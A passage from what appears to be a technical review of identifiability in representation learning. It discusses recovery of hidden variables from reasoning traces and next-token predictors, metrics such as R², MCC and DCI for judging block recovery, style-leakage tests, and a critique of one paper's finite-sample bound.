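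*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes discrete hidden variables. The data are the steps a language model writes while solving a problem, and the hidden variables are choices such as which operation to apply next. Given 2(x + 3) = 14, for example, the model can start by dividing by two or by expanding the brackets.

Their proof uses tables of probabilities instead of derivatives. Suppose the next word is "divide", "halve" or "expand", and the rest of the solution can take one of three forms:

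| Next word | Form A | Form B | Form C |
|---|---|---|---|
| divide | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| halve | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| expand | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

The three forms occur in the same proportions, 8 to 1 to 1, after "divide" and after "halve", so both words express the same hidden choice. The table is the sum of two simpler tables, one for each choice, in which the word and the rest of the solution are independent. The smallest number of such tables, with no negative entries, that add up to the original is its *non-negative rank*. Here the rank is two even though there are three words, so there is a hidden variable with two states.

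The theorem recovers each hidden variable separately, up to the names of its states. This is component-wise recovery for discrete variables. The conditions include the following:

- Each hidden variable has a token that bears on no other hidden variable and takes more values than the variable has states.
- Different states lead to different continuations.
- No two hidden variables have exactly the same neighbours.
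- Low ranks come from the hidden structure and not from coincidences in the probabilities.

The theorem also defines a hidden state as the coarsest summary of its tokens that keeps their predictive information, so the state cannot distinguish two choices with identical consequences.

The proof starts from the tokens and works upwards, treating recovered states as the tokens of the next level. Because it compares variables within a level, it does not need an auxiliary variable and avoids the problem with the lower levels of the image hierarchy. In practice, no data set could fill the tables, because they need a column for each continuation and even short continuations take too many forms.

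The data must also be varied enough. Fine-tuning on worked solutions often uses one standard solution per problem. If these solutions account for 60% of the probability of all valid ones, a distribution that leaves out the other 40% fits the training data as well as the full distribution does. Kong and colleagues show that the absolute differences between the two distributions add up to 2 × 0.4 = 0.8.

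Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries its own solutions and receives a reward for correct ones, can supply some of the missing variety. Suppose a useful step appears in 10% of attempts, and attempts succeed 60% of the time with it and 20% without it. The step then appears in 0.06/0.24 = 25% of successful attempts, so rewarding success favors it, but this can't help with a step that the model never tries.

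### What a next-token predictor determines

A language model predicts the next token y from a context x. It usually does so by turning the context into a vector f(x) with d entries and comparing it with a vector w_y for each token:

log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f(x) · (w_y − w_{y₀})

where y₀ is a reference token. Time-contrastive learning uses the same formula, with segment labels in place of tokens. If two models assign the same probabilities in every context, their right-hand sides are equal for every y. Suppose the differences w_y − w_{y₀} for some set of d tokens are linearly independent in both models. Solving these d equations gives

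f̂(x) = A · f(x)

for an invertible matrix A. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Kong and colleagues cite papers from 2024 and 2025 by Marconato, Liu and others that establish linear guarantees of this general kind for language models.

Because the tokens are only labels in these equations, the argument works for discrete text without an invertible mixing function. But the argument compares two models with each other, so to conclude that f recovers the true latent variables, we also have to assume that the true log probabilities depend on those variables through the same formula. The guarantee is then stronger than block recovery because it rules out nonlinear distortion, though it still allows linear mixing. If the true variables are sentiment and tense, a linear classifier can predict either one from f, but changing a single coordinate of f may alter both.

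The equality also has to be nearly exact. If the vectors for the chosen tokens almost line up in some direction, solving the equations magnifies small differences in the predicted probabilities, as with domains that almost lined up. Two models with nearly identical predictions can then have representations that are far from linearly related.

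## How can one tell whether a trained model has recovered the block?

Researchers check whether a model has recovered the content by examining the learned code directly, because a model can fit the data well without recovering it. They usually do this on simulated data or rendered images, for which they know the true latent variables.

### Scores for blocks and for single variables

The standard test is to predict the true variables from the learned block. Von Kügelgen and colleagues use kernel ridge regression with a Gaussian kernel, which predicts the value at a new point from training points where the block has similar values. With enough data, this regression can approximate any continuous function, so it can predict the content however much the block distorts it. They fit the regression on 20,480 data points and measure R² on other points.

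MCC is meant for single variables. *CausalVerse* (2025), a benchmark of simulated scenes, correlates every true variable with every learned one, pairs them one to one to maximize the total absolute correlation, and averages over the pairs. When a code has more outputs than true variables, an "over-complete" version keeps only the best-matching outputs.

DCI disentanglement starts from models that predict each true variable from the code, and records how much each learned coordinate contributes to each prediction. If pⱼ is the share of a coordinate's contribution that goes to variable j, out of n variables, the coordinate scores

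1 + Σⱼ pⱼ · logₙ pⱼ

This score is 1 if the coordinate helps predict only one variable and 0 if it helps predict all of them equally. With two variables and shares of 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.53.

The scores can disagree. Let c₁, c₂ and s be independent standard Gaussians, with c₁ and c₂ as the content:

| Learned code | Recovers the block? | R², content from code | R², code from content | MCC for content |
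|---|---|---|---|---|
| (c₁, c₂) | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (c₁ + c₂, c₁ − c₂) | yes | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| (c₁³, c₂³) | yes | 1 | 1 | 0.77 |
| (c₁, c₁) | no, loses c₂ | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| (c₁, c₂ + s) | no, mixes in style | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| (c₁, c₂, s) | no, adds style | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |

Predicting content from the code tests whether the code holds all the content, and predicting the code from content tests whether it holds anything else. Published evaluations usually omit the second test. MCC can support a claim of component-wise recovery, but it cannot replace either test for a block, because the code (c₁, c₂ + s), which contains style, has a higher MCC than two codes that recover the block perfectly. MCC also penalises the cubes, which are a valid component-wise solution, because it measures linear correlation. DCI disentanglement can show that coordinates do not mix variables, but it gives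 (c₁, c₁) a perfect score although c₂ is missing.

*What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) follows common practice by reporting MCC for the block that varies and R² for the block that stays fixed. *CausalVerse* treats an R² of 1 as perfect block recovery. This is correct if the code has exactly as many outputs as there are content variables and all the functions are smooth. The content is then some function φ of the code, c = φ(ĉ), and differentiating with respect to c and s gives

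(∂φ/∂ĉ) · (∂ĉ/∂c) = I and (∂φ/∂ĉ) · (∂ĉ/∂s) = 0

The first equation makes the square matrix ∂φ/∂ĉ invertible, so the second equation implies that the code cannot depend on style. The argument fails for codes with more outputs than content variables, such as (c₁, c₂, s). It also requires a score of exactly 1, which no experiment reaches. With one content variable c and an independent style variable s, the code c + 0.2s depends on style but still has an R² of 0.96 for content.

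Correlation between the true variables distorts MCC further. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) kept the encoders fixed and varied only this correlation. As it increased, the MCC of an encoder that mixed the variables linearly rose towards that of a perfect encoder. For example, the code (c₁ + 0.5c₂, c₂ + 0.5c₁) has an MCC of 0.89 when c₁ and c₂ are independent and 0.99 when their correlation is 0.9. The effect was stronger with more variables.

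### When content predicts style

Dependence between content and style causes a similar problem for R². Suppose content c is standard Gaussian and style is s = 2c + e, where e is independent standard Gaussian noise. Content accounts for four of the five units of variance in s, so a perfect content code predicts style with an R² of 0.80. For s = bc + e, R² is b²/(1 + b²).

In the 2021 simulation, the style score reached 0.80 although the encoder had recovered the content. Each style variable in that simulation is a random combination of five content variables plus noise. When the variables within each block are independent, averaging the same formula over the random coefficients gives an expected style score of 0.78. Daunhawer and colleagues ran this case with a single mixing function and measured 0.79, which content alone can explain. The version that scored 0.80 also has dependence within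 the blocks, so 0.78 is only a rough guide there.

When content does not influence style, a perfect content code would score 0, so the 0.37 that von Kügelgen and colleagues reported for that case indicates that their content code contains some style information.

A researcher who knows the true variables can first measure how well the true content predicts style, then treat only the learned content block's accuracy above that baseline as a sign of leakage. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that R² is hard to interpret when style depends on content, so their main simulation uses independent variables.

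*The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (2025) calls R² "a metric for predictability, not for identifiability" and proposes a score called T-MEX, based on tests of conditional independence. If a code depends on content c alone, style s contains no further information about the code once c is known. If the code is instead c + 0.2s, it rises with s among items with the same content, and such a test would detect this. With enough data, the test can detect even a tiny dependence on style, so it is best combined with a measure of the size of that dependence, such as how well the true content predicts the code.

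### Shuffling the content

Daunhawer and colleagues break the dependence more directly, when testing the encoder. They shuffle the content values among the items in a batch but keep each item's style. They then generate new observations from these combinations, encode them and fit new regressions. Content no longer predicts style in the shuffled data, so a regression can predict style from the code only if the code contains style information.

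In the Gaussian example with s = 2c + e, the test separates a pure code from one with a small leak:

| Code | Content R², before | Style R², before | Content R², after | Style R², after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| c + 0.2s | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.17 |

For their simulation with two modalities, where each style variable changes with probability 0.75, they obtained these scores:

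| Dependence within blocks | Content influences style | Style, before | Style, after | Shuffled content | Original content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| yes | no | 0.56 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| no | yes | 0.87 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| yes | yes | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.91 | 0.28 |

When content influenced style but the blocks had no internal dependence, the style score fell from 0.87 to 0.03, so nearly all of the original score had come from the content. With dependence inside the blocks, a substantial style score remained. In the last row, the code also predicted the original content, although that content now affected the observation only through the style it had helped produce. Style was unrecoverable in only two of these four cases, although Daunhawer and colleagues conclude that it cannot be recovered when the code has the right size.

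The scores before and after come from different training runs. The encoders for the shuffling test were trained for three million steps, ten times as long as before, so longer training may explain part of the change. Shuffling also creates combinations that are rare in the training data. In the Gaussian example, the standard deviation of s − 2c rises from 1 to 3, and an encoder is not guaranteed to work well so far from its training data. The test also needs the true mixing function to produce the new observations, so it only works on simulated or rendered data.

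### Codes of the wrong size

The style leakage in the second row fits the earlier explanation that dependent content leaves the encoder with spare capacity. In the 2021 simulation, von Kügelgen and colleagues could predict five dependent content variables almost perfectly from just three encoder outputs. The theorem allows such dependence, but it describes an encoder that captures all variation in content, however small. In practice, encoding style may improve the training objective more than encoding the smallest variations in content.

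When the number of content variables is unknown, the loss on new data can help estimate it. Daunhawer and colleagues trained encoders of different sizes and looked for an "elbow", the size at which the slope of the loss changes. In the simulation, the elbow appeared at five, the correct number. With images and captions, it appeared between two and four, and the correct number was three.

They also varied the number of style and modality-specific variables while keeping the content and the code size fixed. The code still contained only content, but the training loss fell more slowly when there were more of these variables. Recovery may therefore need more data or longer training, even though the theorem sets no limit on the number of style variables.

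Extra dimensions in the code did not always encode style. Daunhawer and colleagues rendered pairs of teapot images, one with a rubber texture and the other with a metallic one. When the latent variables were independent, the code left out style at every size they tried. In a version of the image–caption data with independent variables, however, the code included the object's colour once it had more than four dimensions. The teapot scenes have only continuous variables, while the content shared by images and captions is discrete.

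### Discrete or unstable content

A further simulation tested discrete variables, each with three to ten possible values. When style or modality-specific variables were discrete and content was continuous, the content score stayed at 0.99 or above and predictions of the other variables were no better than chance. When content was discrete and style was continuous, the encoders captured a lot of style if the content variables had few possible values, and much less if they had many.

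Contrastive training can explain this. Five content variables with three values each have only 243 combinations. In a batch of 6,144 pairs, each combination appears about 25 times, so even a perfect content code leaves about 25 candidates for the right partner. The encoder can use style that is similar in both views to choose among them. With ten values per variable, there are 100,000 combinations, and content alone usually identifies the partner. Researchers should therefore expect some style in the code if the content of interest is a handful of object classes.

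Content may also fail to match exactly within pairs. Daunhawer and colleagues mention measurement errors and hidden objects as causes, and note that such errors make content and style harder to distinguish. A contrastive encoder without a tight limit on its size can encode anything its two inputs share, even approximately. A high score for a variable then shows that the variable helps match pairs, but not that it stays the same within each pair.

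Theory for approximate recovery is still at an early stage. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) gives a theorem for recovering blocks approximately and leaves single variables to future work. It tests the theorem on data generated to satisfy the assumptions, and aligns the learned variables with the true ones before computing R². Good scores on such data support the theorem but do not show how often real data meet its assumptions.

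### Losses near the minimum

The theorems on paired views describe encoders that reach the lowest possible loss, but training stops above it. A trained encoder can therefore keep some style in its code, and it can keep more when style changes less between views. Suppose the code is c + ws, where the content c is the same in both views, c and the style s are independent standard Gaussians, and w is the weight on style. The average squared difference between paired codes is then w² times the average squared difference between paired styles.

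If the second view has a completely new style, the squared difference in style between the views averages 2. An alignment error of 0.01 between the codes then allows a weight w on style with w² = 0.005, so style accounts for only 0.5% of the code's variance. If the augmentation only shifts style by a random amount with standard deviation 0.1, the squared difference averages 0.01. The same alignment error then allows w = 1, and half the code's variance comes from style. A small alignment error is therefore good evidence that the code excludes style only if style differs widely between views.

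The scores also depend on the training method. Von Kügelgen and colleagues repeated their image experiments with Barlow Twins, which aligns paired codes while keeping different outputs uncorrelated. With small crops and colour distortion, raising the weight on decorrelation to ten times its default lowered the R² for predicting background hue from the code from 0.85 to 0.16, and raised accuracy on the object's class from 0.81 to 0.99. The augmentations were the same in both cases, so one cannot tell from the scores of a single training run which variables the augmentations leave fixed.

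### How many samples are enough?

There is little theory on how much data is needed to recover latent variables. Yao and colleagues list finite-sample errors among the gaps they address only by experiment. One of the few results for blocks is the 2021 bound by Lyu and colleagues on leakage from private variables. In 2022, Qi Lyu and Xiao Fu published a bound for recovering single variables by contrastive learning with an auxiliary variable.

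Jiang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, claims a much sharper result for the same problem. It states that the number of samples needed is proportional to

d / (ε² · Δ)

where d is the number of latent variables, ε is 1 minus the MCC, and Δ measures how much the latent distributions differ between values of the auxiliary variable. The proof does not support this. It bounds the excess loss, the gap between the trained encoder's loss and the best possible one, by an expression that contains √(d/n) for n samples. It then concludes that the excess loss shrinks like d/n, but for large n the square root is the larger term. With the correct rate, the rest of the argument makes the required number of samples grow like 1/ε⁴, so halving the error takes 16 times as much data instead of four.

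The experiments do not support the claim either. The theory predicts that the error will fall by a factor of 4.5 between 500 and 10,000 samples, but in the most favourable of the 15 training set-ups it fell by about 0.4%. In one experiment with ten latent variables and Δ = 1, 5,000 samples were enough for an error of 0.10, but in another with the same settings the errors were between 0.53 and 0.65. Jiang attributes the flat results to imperfect optimisation, but that explanation does not repair the proof. The paper's definition of MCC also lets several outputs match the same true variable, so a code that repeats one variable d times would score 1. The paper's rule of thumb of 500d/Δ samples is therefore not a sound basis for planning an experiment.

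### When the true variables are unknown

Some real-image datasets record how each scene was set up, which allows the same tests as simulated data. Even then, a low content score may only mean that the images do not show the variable clearly, as with object shape in the robotic-arm images. With colour distortion, however, the contrastive code lost information about object size that the images contained. It predicted size with an R² of 0.16, compared with 0.47 for the supervised network of von Kügelgen and colleagues.

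Most real data come without such records, so researchers need indirect checks. One is to train the model several times and predict each run's content code from another's. If two codes are both invertible functions of the true content, each must be an invertible function of the other, so poor prediction in either direction shows that at least one run has failed. This can reveal the style-dependent rotation if the angles differ between runs. But runs can all fail in the same way, as all three did when von Kügelgen and colleagues trained with small crops alone and the code kept only the background hue.

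Another check is whether a classifier trained on the learned content works in a new domain. Success is useful in itself, but it may come from other parts of the training, as with the entropy loss that produced most of the gains on PACS. The classifier can also succeed when the learned content includes style that happens not to affect the labels. Failure is ambiguous too, because the relation between content and label may differ in the new domain. Researchers can also train a classifier to guess the domain from the learned content. If it does better than chance, the distribution of the learned content differs between domains, but chance-level accuracy does not rule out the rotation.

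For models that generate images, a more revealing test is to combine the content code of one image with the style code of another. If the model has learned the style-dependent rotation, changing only the style would visibly change the content, for instance from one breed of dog to another. A person, or a classifier trained separately on labelled images, has to judge whether the content has changed. Encoding the new image is not enough, because an encoder that inverts its own decoder returns the same content code even when the decoder has produced a different breed. The test can miss changes that the judge cannot see, and if content and style are dependent, some combinations will look unnatural even when the model is correct.

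A small set of matched pairs, kept out of training, can test the value of content directly. For example, a researcher could photograph 100 cups under several lamps and check that the codes for each cup agree. This would reveal the rotation even in a model trained only on unpaired domains. A constant code would also pass, so the researcher must also check that the codes differ between cups. The result applies only to the kinds of style that vary across the photographs, and it cannot show that the code holds every content variable, because a few of them may be enough to distinguish 100 cups.
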